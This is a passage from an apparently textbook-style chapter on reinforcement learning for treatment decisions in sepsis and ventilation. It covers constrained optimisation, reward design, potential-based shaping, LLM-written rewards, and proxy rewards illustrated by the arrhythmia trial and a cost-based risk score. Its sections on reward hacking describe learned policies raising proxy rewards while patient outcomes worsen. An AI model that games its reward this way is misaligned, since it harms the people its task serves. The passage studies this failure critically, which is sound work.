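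Maximising expected reward does not by itself explain these failures, because the best possible policy in the diagnostic task also maximises expected reward and handles the emergency correctly. The trained model fell short of that policy. The easiest way to raise its average reward was to ask one fewer question, a gain of 0.03, in the many cases where this made little difference. Correcting a fault in 3% of cases changes the average only slightly, so a learning method that follows the average does little to correct it. An evaluator can find such a fault by reporting results for high-risk cases separately, which requires deciding in advance which cases are high-risk.

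### Limits with a price

Instead of hoping that the reward will keep a harm rare, a team can set a limit on it. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost $c$ for each step, separate from the reward, and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return, $C(\pi)$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. The usual method of solution uses the *Lagrangian*

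$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,[\,C(\pi) - d\,], \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of cost $c$ subtracts from the reward. For any fixed $\lambda$, the problem is an ordinary one with reward $r - \lambda c$, and the Bellman equation applies. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost is below it.

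If a hospital choosing between policies A and B allows at most one grave injury per 100 patients, it cannot use B for everyone, because B causes five. Its best option is to assign one patient in five to B at random and the rest to A, which gives a mean return of 80.1 and just meets the limit. If each injury instead subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the return, the two policies tie at $\lambda = 10$. B is best for every patient below that value, and A is best above it. No fixed penalty makes the one-in-five mixture the only best choice, although the mixture solves the constrained problem. A constrained problem may therefore have no deterministic optimal policy, unlike an ordinary Markov decision process.

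A fixed penalty does not prohibit an outcome either. Suppose a team tries to rule out a disaster by giving it a reward of −1,000. A treatment that causes the disaster in one patient in 1,000 loses $1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1$ unit of expected reward. If it gains 2 units in some other way, it remains optimal, and the disaster will happen to about 1,000 of every million patients. To exclude the treatment, the penalty has to be larger than the gain divided by the probability. For a gain of 2 and a chance of one in a million, the penalty must exceed two million. At that size, an error of 0.0001 in an estimated probability changes a treatment's value by 200 units, so the estimates for rare events would determine which treatment is chosen. Rigter adds that large negative rewards can make it hard to understand what an algorithm is optimising. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement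 Learning in Healthcare*, concludes that a strict clinical exclusion should not take the form of a large negative reward alone, since the optimisation can override it in exchange for other gains.

### Thirty penalty points for the AI Clinician

A retrospective study of sepsis records shows how many hazardous decisions can remain after a policy is penalised for them. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) examined the AI Clinician, the policy for fluids and vasopressors from Komorowski's 2018 study. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often clinicians had taken them across 984,269 recorded decision points. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

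| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

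Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each recorded decision that met one of these descriptions, and retrained the policy. They chose 30 by trial and error.

Festor and colleagues counted 21,489 hazardous decisions by the clinicians, 20,079 recommended by the original AI Clinician and 18,929 recommended by the retrained version. (The four rows for clinicians add up to 22,489, and overlap between the two low-pressure rows could account for at most 356 of the difference.) The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians, but only about 6% fewer than the version without the penalty. Festor and colleagues present this as evidence that changing the reward can improve safety without much loss of performance. The penalty reduced hazardous decisions on their measure, but it did not prohibit them.

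The study's evidence on performance is weak. The estimated value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for the clinicians. But the 90 includes the new penalties and the 99.5 does not, so the two figures measure different things. The study also did not assess what happened to patients after safe and hazardous decisions.

The labels may be wrong for some patients. Festor and colleagues point out that doctors deliberately raise blood pressure with vasopressors after certain brain haemorrhages, and that some patients left with low pressure were probably dying and no longer receiving full treatment. If the state does not include such reasons, an absolute ban would block the right treatment for the haemorrhage patients. A strict limit therefore needs either a fuller description of the patient or a clinician with the authority to override it.

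### Limits on single actions

A limit on an expected cost restricts only the average across patients, so it can allow severe harm to a few. Suppose that a ward allows an average of 0.1 hours (six minutes) of dangerously low blood pressure per patient. The ward would meet this limit if every patient had six minutes, but also if one patient in 100 had ten hours, which could be fatal, and the rest had none. Zhao warns that expected limits may be insufficient when a rare violation is severe, and suggests guardrails on individual actions. A limit on the CVaR of the cost would also distinguish the two cases, because the worst-affected 1% of patients average six minutes in the first and ten hours in the second.

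No policy can guarantee that a patient will not die, so a strict ban on deaths would rule out every treatment. A team can, however, ban specific actions, because it controls which treatments it gives. The Bellman equation then takes the maximum over only the permitted actions in each state, so a banned action is never chosen, however high its estimated value. Alternatively, the team can train the policy without the ban and add a filter that checks each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

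In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) tried a Lagrangian and a filter together on a simulated sepsis benchmark derived from hospital records, with four constraints based on clinical guidelines. The policy trained with the Lagrangian had the lowest violation rate of all the learning methods compared, but it was still 22.88%. The filter reduced the rate to 0.41% and changed roughly 21% of the policy's decisions.

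Replacing a fifth of the decisions produces a different policy, which needs its own evaluation because the 78.4% survival rate that Zhang and Mi report for the Lagrangian policy may not apply to it. A filter can also block an action that an earlier decision depended on. For example, a policy might withhold vasopressors now as part of a plan to give the maximum dose at the next review, when the filter might forbid it. Building the permitted set into the Bellman equation avoids this problem, because the value of waiting is then calculated with the later ban included.

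How well a permitted set of actions protects patients depends on the knowledge used to choose it. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricts each of five ventilator settings to a range that is clinically reasonable for patients with respiratory failure, so the policy can choose only from 13,440 combinations. But a pressure that is reasonable for most patients may harm one with very stiff lungs. Within the permitted range, the method relies on a softer measure, a training penalty that discourages settings clinicians did not use and becomes stronger when the model is uncertain. Yu and colleagues tested the resulting policy on 98 simulated patients.

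### Dead ends

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The patient may live for hours or days after entering it. A warning at that point is too late, so the aim is to identify treatments that are likely to lead to a dead end while clinicians can still avoid them.

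Their method applies two reward functions to the same records, without discounting. One gives −1 for death and 0 otherwise. Its optimal action value $Q_D^*(s,a)$ lies between −1 and 0, and $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$, assuming the best possible care from then on. In a dead end, this probability is 1 for every treatment. The other function gives +1 for survival and 0 otherwise, and its optimal value $Q_R^*$ is the highest achievable probability of survival. Either value function would be enough if it were known exactly, but both are estimated from limited data, so Fatemi and colleagues use the second to confirm conclusions drawn from the first.

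The rule for avoiding treatments is

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a).$$

The probability that a policy chooses a treatment may not exceed the highest chance of survival possible after that treatment. If a treatment leads to death or a dead end with a probability of 80%, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. The limit is zero only for a treatment that is certain to end in death, and the rule is fairly lenient for all others. With 25 possible actions, for example, a policy that chooses completely at random picks each one 4% of the time, which the rule allows for any treatment that leaves at least a 4% chance of survival.

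Recommending the best treatment requires knowing how all the alternatives would have turned out, but advising against a treatment may only require evidence that patients in a similar state who received it nearly always died. In retrospective intensive-care data on sepsis, Fatemi and colleagues estimate that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced their chances of survival, some of them as early as 24 hours before death. The estimated values also worsened four to eight hours before clinicians visibly intervened.

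Whether these states were truly dead ends is harder to establish. Records can show that every patient in a certain condition died under the treatments they received, but not that an untried treatment would have failed. Doctors also stop treating some patients whom they judge hopeless, and those patients' deaths make the condition look impossible to survive. If a hospital used the dead-end label to decide when to withdraw treatment, its future records would contain more such deaths, and the next model trained on them would label the condition a dead end with higher confidence.

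## Reward functions used in clinical studies

The dead-end method scores only survival and death. Many clinical studies use more detailed rewards, partly because survival leaves out much of what patients care about, and partly because a single reward at the end of a stay gives an algorithm little information for judging eighteen separate decisions.

In sepsis, Wu, Li and colleagues (*A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, 2023) combined a reward for 90-day survival with one for any fall in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 to 4, so the worst total is 24. Yu and Huang (*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, 2023) compared seven rewards built from scores and test results, including lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Parbhoo, Gottesman and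 colleagues (*Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, 2018) trained a model to predict death in hospital and used its estimate as a penalty at every step.

Research on mechanical ventilation uses measures specific to that treatment. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, counted the days a patient spends alive and off the ventilator. Chang and Kuo (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for ICU Ventilator Settings*, rewarded extubation readiness, meaning that a simulated patient met the guideline for removing the breathing tube.

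| Reward | When it arrives | What it leaves out | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to discharge from intensive care | Once, at discharge or death | Later deaths, disability, suffering | A comparison reward in *medR* |
| Survival to 90 days | Once, long after the last decision | Disability, suffering | Wu and colleagues |
| Change in SOFA score | Every step | Harm outside the six organ systems, recovery after the stay | Wu and colleagues |
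| Change in lactate or blood pressure | Every step | The reason for the change | Yu and Huang |
| Estimated risk of death | Every step | Everything except death, and errors in the prediction | Parbhoo and colleagues |
| Ventilator-free days | Once, or spread over the stay | Disability, quality of life off the ventilator | Yousuf and colleagues |
| Extubation readiness | After six hours within the guideline | Whether the patient later needs the tube again | Chang and Kuo |
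| Viral load and immune cells in HIV | At each visit, about every six months | Side effects, other illnesses | Parbhoo and colleagues |
| Disability grade after stroke | Once, usually at 90 days | Differences within a grade, such as speech or mood | The usual main outcome of stroke trials |
| Quality-adjusted life years | Every year | How far a patient's own view of a condition differs from the standard weights | Chen and Marrero's simulation of blood-pressure treatment |

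Test results are better substitutes for outcomes in some diseases than in others. In HIV, the virus causes the damage and the drugs act on the virus, so drug regulators accept a fall in viral load as evidence that a treatment works. No score in sepsis is linked as directly to survival. The HIV reward used by Parbhoo and colleagues subtracts 0.7 times the logarithm of the viral load, adds 0.6 times the logarithm of the count of CD4 cells (immune cells that the virus destroys), and subtracts 0.2 for each mutation of the virus. Once tests can no longer detect the virus, a fixed bonus of 5 replaces the viral-load term. This bonus is as large as the penalty for 25 mutations, although mutations can make the virus resistant to later drugs.

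### The AI Clinician

Many later sepsis studies have borrowed parts of the AI Clinician's 2018 design. Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from 17,083 stays in the MIMIC-III database, which comes from one Boston hospital, and tested it on about 79,000 stays at other American hospitals. They described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm grouped similar descriptions into 750 states. The actions were 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

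Komorowski and colleagues set the reward at +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no intermediate rewards. Survival meant being alive after 90 days in the Boston data and at hospital discharge in the other data. The discount factor was 0.99, so that late deaths would count nearly as much as early ones. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting how often patients moved from one state to another, then solved the model by policy iteration. They repeated this 500 times on different divisions of the data and kept the policy whose value had the highest lower confidence limit.

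They claimed that this policy had a reliably higher value than the clinicians' treatment, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. All this evidence was retrospective, and Russell Jeter and colleagues disputed it the following year.

The last decision comes about two days after the onset of sepsis, but the outcome is measured almost three months later, after the patient has received other care. The model places that outcome at the end of the 72-hour record, as if nothing in between affected it. For this reason, *medR* uses survival to discharge from intensive care in its comparison rewards, arguing that a policy should be judged only on outcomes it can control. A policy penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might learn that stabilising and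 discharging the patient was a mistake. The argument has some merit as a point about learning from noisy data. But the shorter measure would also count a patient who leaves intensive care and dies on an ordinary ward a week later as a success, which few families would accept.

Later work changed most of the other parts too. Yu and Huang used one-hour steps, and Wu and colleagues replaced the 750 groups with a neural network that takes 37 measurements directly. Because learned policies tended to recommend high vasopressor doses, their method also learns from clinicians' recorded actions, instead of searching for better ones, when a patient's SOFA score is below 5. The most common change to the reward has been to add intermediate rewards, which a group including Komorowski had already tried in 2017.

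### Sparse and dense rewards

A *sparse* reward is zero at nearly every step, while a *dense* reward gives some information at most steps. The data of Wu and colleagues contain 276,232 four-hour records from 17,083 patients, so survival gives only one result for about every 16 records. The algorithm must work out which decisions contributed to that result, a problem known as credit assignment. Chance makes this harder, because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very ill one may die despite excellent care. These effects average out over enough patients, but few may have received a particular dose in a particular condition.

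SOFA scores and laboratory results allow the algorithm to learn something from every decision. However, they measure only part of health, and a treatment can change them directly, so a reward based on such measures can favour or penalise a treatment whether or not it benefits the patient. For example, a reward for higher blood pressure favours vasopressors because they raise it. A reward for a lower SOFA score penalises them, because SOFA grades a patient's circulation as worse if the patient needs vasopressors, even when the drug has restored a normal pressure.

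A reward function that counts both survival and changes in the SOFA score has to weight one against the other. Wu and colleagues give 24 points for survival, −24 for death and 0.6 for each point by which SOFA falls. The difference between survival and death is 48 points, so one SOFA point is worth as much as 1.25 percentage points of survival. Without a discount, rises and falls in SOFA cancel, and only the difference between the first and last scores counts. A policy that lowered SOFA by four points more than another, on average, could therefore lead to almost five more deaths per hundred patients and still have the higher expected reward. Wu and colleagues took the weights from earlier work and list the narrowness of the reward among the study's limitations.

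The two-treatment example shows how small a bonus can change the answer. Keep the rewards of +1 for recovery and −1 for death, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that aggressive care raises the patient's blood pressure at every step while cautious care does not. If the team adds a bonus $b$ for each rise, the values are

$$V_A = \frac{0.4 + b}{1 - 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.4 + b}{0.82}, \qquad V_C = \frac{0.25}{1 - 0.65 \times 0.9} \approx 0.602.$$

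Aggressive care becomes optimal when the bonus $b$ exceeds about 0.094, less than 5% of the two-point difference between recovery and death. This would lower survival from 85.7% to 75%. Without discounting, the threshold is 0.171. A team could easily choose 0.1, believing that such a small bonus would only help the algorithm learn.

### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add intermediate rewards that leaves the optimal policy alone. The team first chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that expresses how promising it looks. It then adds to the original reward, at every step from $s$ to $s'$, the amount

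$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

A patient who moves to a more promising state earns a credit, and a patient who moves back pays for it. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted total of these additions is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k \big[\gamma \Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Everything in the middle cancels, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign when the patient arrives and once with a minus sign, at the same discounted weight, when the patient moves on. If the potential of every terminal state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The starting state is the same whatever the team does next, so every action value in a state falls by the same amount:

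$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

The best action therefore stays the same, and all policies, including the imperfect ones that learning methods produce, keep their ranking in each state. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. They also showed that an addition of any other form can change the optimal policy in some problems.

Applying this to the blood-pressure bonus requires the state to record whether the pressure is raised. If raised pressure has a potential of 0.5 and everything else has a potential of zero, a rise in pressure that leaves the patient unstable adds $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ to the reward. If the patient recovers or dies at the next step, the addition is −0.5, or −0.45 after discounting. The total is zero, so cautious care remains optimal. The earlier bonus changed which care was optimal because the team added it repeatedly and never subtracted it.

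Added rewards that cancel can still help the algorithm learn, because a good potential gives it early information about where a decision is leading. With a perfect potential, $\Phi = V^*$, it would need to look only one step ahead. In the two-treatment example, the expected shaped reward for one step would be 0 for cautious care and −0.094 for aggressive care. This is the same 0.094 as before, because a bonus changes the optimal policy exactly when it exceeds the expected reward lost by choosing the worse treatment.

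Most of the clinical score rewards described here fail the condition, for different reasons.

- The SOFA reward of Wu and colleagues comes close. It pays for the difference between consecutive scores but leaves out the discount factor. It also never takes back the credit for the last score, so a patient who dies with a good score earns more than one who dies with a bad score.
- Yu and Huang pass each change through the function tanh, which flattens large changes. A two-point rise in SOFA in one step costs 0.96, while two falls of one point earn 0.76 each. Before weighting and discounting, a patient who deteriorates suddenly and recovers slowly gains 0.56 for ending up where they started.
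- Parbhoo and colleagues add up the logarithm of the odds of death at every step in sepsis. This charges for the level of risk instead of its change. At a 90% risk each step costs 2.2, so unless death has a cost of its own, an early death stops the charges.
- Yousuf and colleagues and Chang and Kuo pay for every hour in which vital signs are within a safe range. On its own this would reward keeping a stable patient on the ventilator, and both studies subtract a point per hour to prevent it.

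A reward function that fails the condition can still be appropriate if the team values organ function in itself, because organ function should then affect the optimal policy. It is a mistake if the team added a score only to speed up learning and didn't notice that the score also changed the goal.

### Comparing rewards on the same patients

The retrospective study by Yu and Huang used MIMIC-III records of 14,012 patients. Yu and Huang used a decision-tree method to identify blood oxygen pressure and clotting time as the measurements most closely related to death. They combined these in different ways with two organ-failure scores (SOFA and a quick bedside version), blood pressure and lactate. An algorithm inferred the weights from clinicians' decisions.

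| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| Organ-failure scores | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure, lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen, clotting time | 14.7% |
| Organ-failure scores, blood pressure, lactate | 14.1% |
| Organ-failure scores, blood oxygen, clotting time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen, clotting time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' treatment | 14.5% |

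The choice of reward moved estimated mortality by almost six percentage points, from well below the clinicians' figure to well above it. The reward based on blood pressure and lactate alone gave the worst result, and adding two more measurements to it gave the best. These estimates don't show that any of the rewards saves lives, because Yu and Huang did not observe patients treated under the new policies. They estimated each policy's return and converted it to mortality using the relation between returns and deaths in the records. They also report that all seven policies favoured medium doses of both treatments, whereas clinicians most often gave high doses. If the policies were that similar, part of the six-point range may come from the conversion rather than the treatment.

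Policies described as optimal gave opposite advice about vasopressors in two studies that used the same database but different rewards. Yu and Huang's policies recommended about 35% less vasopressor and 40% less fluid than the clinicians gave, while the policies of Wu and colleagues recommended more vasopressor than the clinicians did. The studies also differ in their algorithms, step lengths and selection of patients, so the reward is only one possible cause of the disagreement.

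Chang and Kuo tested policies in a simulator, which made the effect of changing the reward easier to isolate. For each simulated patient, the simulator finds the 100 most similar moments in recorded ventilator stays, keeps those with the same treatment, and uses what happened next to simulate the result. The state includes heart rate, breathing rate and blood oxygen, and the policy sets the oxygen concentration and the ventilator's breathing rate. The standard reward gives 10 points if the patient meets the extubation guideline and −10 otherwise. It also adds points each hour for vital signs in range and subtracts points for abrupt changes, for each hour that passes, and for actions that clinicians did not take with similar patients.

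The study trained seven algorithms with this reward and four variants. For one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, removing the intermediate rewards cut the average time for the most severely ill patients to meet the guideline from 19.9 to 16.2 hours. A likely explanation is that the intermediate rewards give a patient with all vital signs in range one point an hour, which cancels the one-point hourly penalty for the passing of time. Without them, each hour of waiting loses a point. Raising the extubation reward from 10 to 100 also shortened the time for several algorithms, but the policies took more actions without precedent in the records, and fewer patients met the guideline.

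These effects are modest and the baseline is uncertain. In Chang and Kuo's main results, conservative Q-learning with the standard reward took 17.2 hours, not 19.9, which would reduce the improvement to one hour. Simulated clinicians took 55 hours and succeeded with 39% of these patients, while most of the algorithms succeeded with 95%. Much of that advantage may come from the choice of target, since the algorithms were trained on the same guideline used to test them, while real clinicians had other things to consider.

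Yousuf and colleagues object to judging ventilation by mortality because mortality depends heavily on the underlying disease. They mainly use ventilator-free days instead, usually calculated as 28 minus the number of days on the ventilator. A patient who comes off after eight days and survives gets 20, while one who dies on the ventilator gets 0. If a patient comes off on day 8 and dies on day 20, many trials would record 0, but Yousuf and colleagues record 12 to distinguish this patient from one who never came off. Their reward also includes hourly credit for keeping seven measurements, including blood acidity and oxygen, within ranges chosen with clinicians.

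A new reward based on ventilator-free days and safe ranges was tested on retrospective data from 12,572 patients by measuring how closely the learned values followed the aims of treatment. The correlation between a stay's average value and its safe-range credit was 0.37 with this reward, but only 0.04 with a reward that combined the same safe ranges with a terminal ±100 for survival. This is good evidence that a large terminal reward can make an intermediate one irrelevant. It is weaker evidence for the new reward, because learned values should follow whatever is rewarded. The correlation with time on the ventilator was −0.33 under both rewards.

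The way they apply ventilator-free days also has a side effect. To keep the two parts in balance, they pay the same amount at every hour of the stay instead of once at the end. For a survivor who spends $L$ days on the ventilator, the undiscounted total is then proportional to

$$L \times (28 - L),$$

which is largest at 14 days. A patient who needs the ventilator for two weeks earns more from this part of the reward than one who comes off after two days. With the study's hourly discount of 0.99, the peak moves to about seven days. The penalty for each passing hour works against this, and the negative correlation with time on the ventilator suggests that it was strong enough in these data. A different weight on ventilator-free days could reverse that.

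### Rewards written by a language model

Choosing measurements, ranges and weights by hand takes expert time, and a reward designed for one disease may not suit another. *medR* gives most of this work to a language model. The model first selects the most important measurements using summary statistics, such as how often each measurement is missing and how closely it is related to death. *medR* repeats this several times, keeps the measurements selected in most runs, and has clinicians check the result. The model then writes a reward function as code.

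The function has the form of potential-based shaping with a charge for treatment:

$$R = \gamma \Phi(s', t+1) - \Phi(s, t) - \lambda C(a),$$

where $C(a)$ grows with the dose and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The potential is high when measurements are near healthy values. In the published example for sepsis, the targets include a mean blood pressure of 75 and a heart rate of 85. Old measurements count for less, with a 12-hour-old reading keeping about 14% of its weight. The whole potential also halves every 48 hours, to discourage long stays.

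Unlike ordinary shaping, this reward function doesn't add its shaping terms to a reward for survival. If the potential were zero at the end of every stay, the shaping terms would cancel, leaving only the treatment penalty, and the optimal policy would be to give no drugs. *medR* deliberately gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and lets the potential define the goal. In effect, the total reward is a score for the patient's last recorded condition, reduced for the time taken to reach it, minus the penalty for the drugs used.

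In the sepsis example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ per hour, the patient's last condition keeps 61% of its weight after 20 hours and 17% after 72. A patient who died at 20 hours with an undecayed potential of 0.3 would receive a reward of 0.18, while one who was alive at 72 hours with a potential of 0.9 would receive 0.15. Dying patients may usually have potentials low enough to prevent this, but the formula doesn't rule it out. Because older measurements count for less, the potential also jumps when a new blood test confirms that a result is still normal, and the credit goes to whatever dose the patient received during that hour. The instructions to the model exclude measurements that closely reflect treatment, yet the example includes blood pressure and SOFA.

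*medR* generates many candidate reward functions and scores each on recorded stays in three ways. Survival fitness is the correlation between a stay's total reward and a combination of survival and a steady SOFA score. Confidence fitness is higher when stays with more recent measurements earn more reward. Competence fitness is higher when reward goes to stays where the patient improved on low doses. From the candidates that no other candidate dominates, *medR* picks the one closest to the best score on all three. The selected sepsis reward scored 0.68, 0.57 and 0.69, respectively.

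These scores test the reward, not the policy that results from it. They also use some of the same components as the reward, which already penalises doses and gives less weight to old measurements, so the reward should do well on them. In *medR*'s definition of the survival score, SOFA counts as steady only if it stays close to its value on admission, so a patient who improves from 10 to 4 gets no more credit for those hours than one who worsens from 10 to 16.

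To compare policies, *medR* used off-policy evaluation on three retrospective datasets, covering sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. Higher (less negative) numbers are better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clinicians' decisions) | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Scores or test results only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
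| Survival with scores or test results | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| *medR* with GPT-4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

*medR* reports the first column as a 77% improvement over clinicians. However, this improvement is measured with a reward function written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so the table does not measure deaths avoided or any other patient outcome. A percentage also has little meaning on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. The advantage over simpler rewards is clearest in ventilation. In sepsis, the confidence interval overlaps with that of the score-only reward, and in dialysis, with 857 patients, the interval runs from −52.7 to −16.5. The poor result for the survival-only reward in sepsis may show that sparse rewards are hard to learn from, as *medR* argues, but an evaluation based on survival might have ranked the policies differently.

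*Reward the Reward Designer*, a 2025 position paper by Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, argues that reward design is the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical data. Games come with a score, but in medicine someone has to construct, validate and interpret the reward. The paper calls for researchers to benchmark reward functions and publish them as contributions, instead of treating them as a detail of the method. The sepsis and ventilation studies partly support this view, since seemingly minor choices, such as whether to reward ventilator-free days hourly or at the end, can change what a policy is trained to achieve. It is harder to say whether reward design is *the* bottleneck, because even a perfect reward would not supply data on treatments that clinicians never tried. A benchmark would also need a way to score the policies that different rewards produce. Scoring them with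 one of the competing rewards would unfairly favour that reward, so researchers would first have to agree on which patient outcomes matter and how much.

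## Proxy rewards and why optimising them can harm patients

No hospital can write down everything that clinicians and patients want from treatment, so the studies above use *proxy rewards*, measurable quantities that an algorithm maximises in place of the true objective. A proxy can be useful to a doctor. Patients whose SOFA scores fall, for example, are usually getting better. But an algorithm that searches for whatever raises the reward may find ways to raise it that do nothing for the patient, or do harm.

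A proxy reward may lack a term for something that matters, as a survival reward lacks one for disability. It may contain all the right terms but give them the wrong weights. Or it may use a measure that has tracked the true objective only because of how clinicians have behaved so far. For example, early discharge from intensive care may be associated with good outcomes in a hospital's records because doctors discharge early only those patients who are recovering fast. But a policy rewarded for early discharge can increase its reward by sending sick patients to an ordinary ward, and early discharge then stops being a sign of recovery.

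A clinician who reads the formula has a fair chance of spotting a missing term or a bad weight. The discharge fault is harder to catch, because the formula looks sensible and the records support it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) classifies faulty rewards in a similar way and adds faults of scope, where the measure covers only part of the relevant domain. For example, a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion into the side streets.

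### Reward hacking and poor training

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. The bonus for raised blood pressure in the two-treatment example caused this on a small scale. People can easily confuse reward hacking with poor training because both lead to bad treatment. Murphy and Saenz's model mishandled emergencies because it was poorly trained, so better training would have helped. But an algorithm that is reward hacking is succeeding at the task it was given, so better training makes the results worse.

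To find out which problem it has, a team needs to measure the true objective separately at several points during training, because a single early check can mislead. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues trained a program to fly a plane in a video game, using a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. At first the proxy and the true reward rose together, but further training raised the proxy while lowering the true reward.

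### Surrogate endpoints and the arrhythmia trial

Medicine had this problem long before reinforcement learning did. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates save time and money because a drug may lower blood pressure within weeks, while showing a difference in strokes takes years and thousands of patients.

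In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them on the reasonable assumption that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this assumption. Patients first tried the drugs, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main comparison. The drugs had therefore worked in all of these patients, as measured by the surrogate, extra heartbeats. The patients were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

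Debra Echt and colleagues published the full results for encainide and flecainide in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused almost five extra deaths per 100 patients in less than a year, mostly of the kind doctors had hoped to prevent. This evidence is randomised, so it is much stronger than any from retrospective studies of learned policies. The extra heartbeats had been a sign of a damaged heart. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the damage, and in damaged hearts they could set off more dangerous rhythms. A learning algorithm rewarded for reducing extra beats would have recommended the same drugs for the same patients, and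 an evaluation using that reward would have given the policy a high score.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice gave a formal condition for a good surrogate. Roughly, the surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that among patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome doesn't depend on which treatment they had. Arrhythmia suppression failed this condition badly, since patients whose irregular heartbeats were well suppressed did worse if a drug was suppressing them.

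Whether a surrogate meets Prentice's condition depends on the treatment. A measurement may be a good surrogate for one class of drugs and a bad one for another that works through a different mechanism. This is a difficulty for reinforcement learning, which uses one reward to compare many treatments, in sequences that no trial has tested.

### Cost in place of need

American health systems used a commercial risk score to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The score relied on a bad proxy for need, although it did not optimise treatment. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs, on the theory that people who need more care cost more. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined the score in 2019, using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large teaching hospital.

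At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The score predicted costs reasonably accurately, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

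The score only sorted patients. It did not choose treatments to change their costs, so the whole error was already present in the records, and Obermeyer and colleagues could measure it by comparing scores with illness. Now imagine a program that chooses treatments and earns reward for low costs. It can lower costs by preventing illness, but also by giving less care or by making appointments harder to get. Nobody could read the size of the resulting harm from old records, because the records come from a time when no program was doing this. A more skilful program would also do it more thoroughly, whereas a more skilful predictor of cost leaves the gap between cost and need about where it was. (Prediction is not always so passive. If doctors learn that certain entries raise a patient's score, they may start to record them more often.)

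### When two rewards can conflict

It would be useful to know which proxies are safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approach this through pairs of rewards. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

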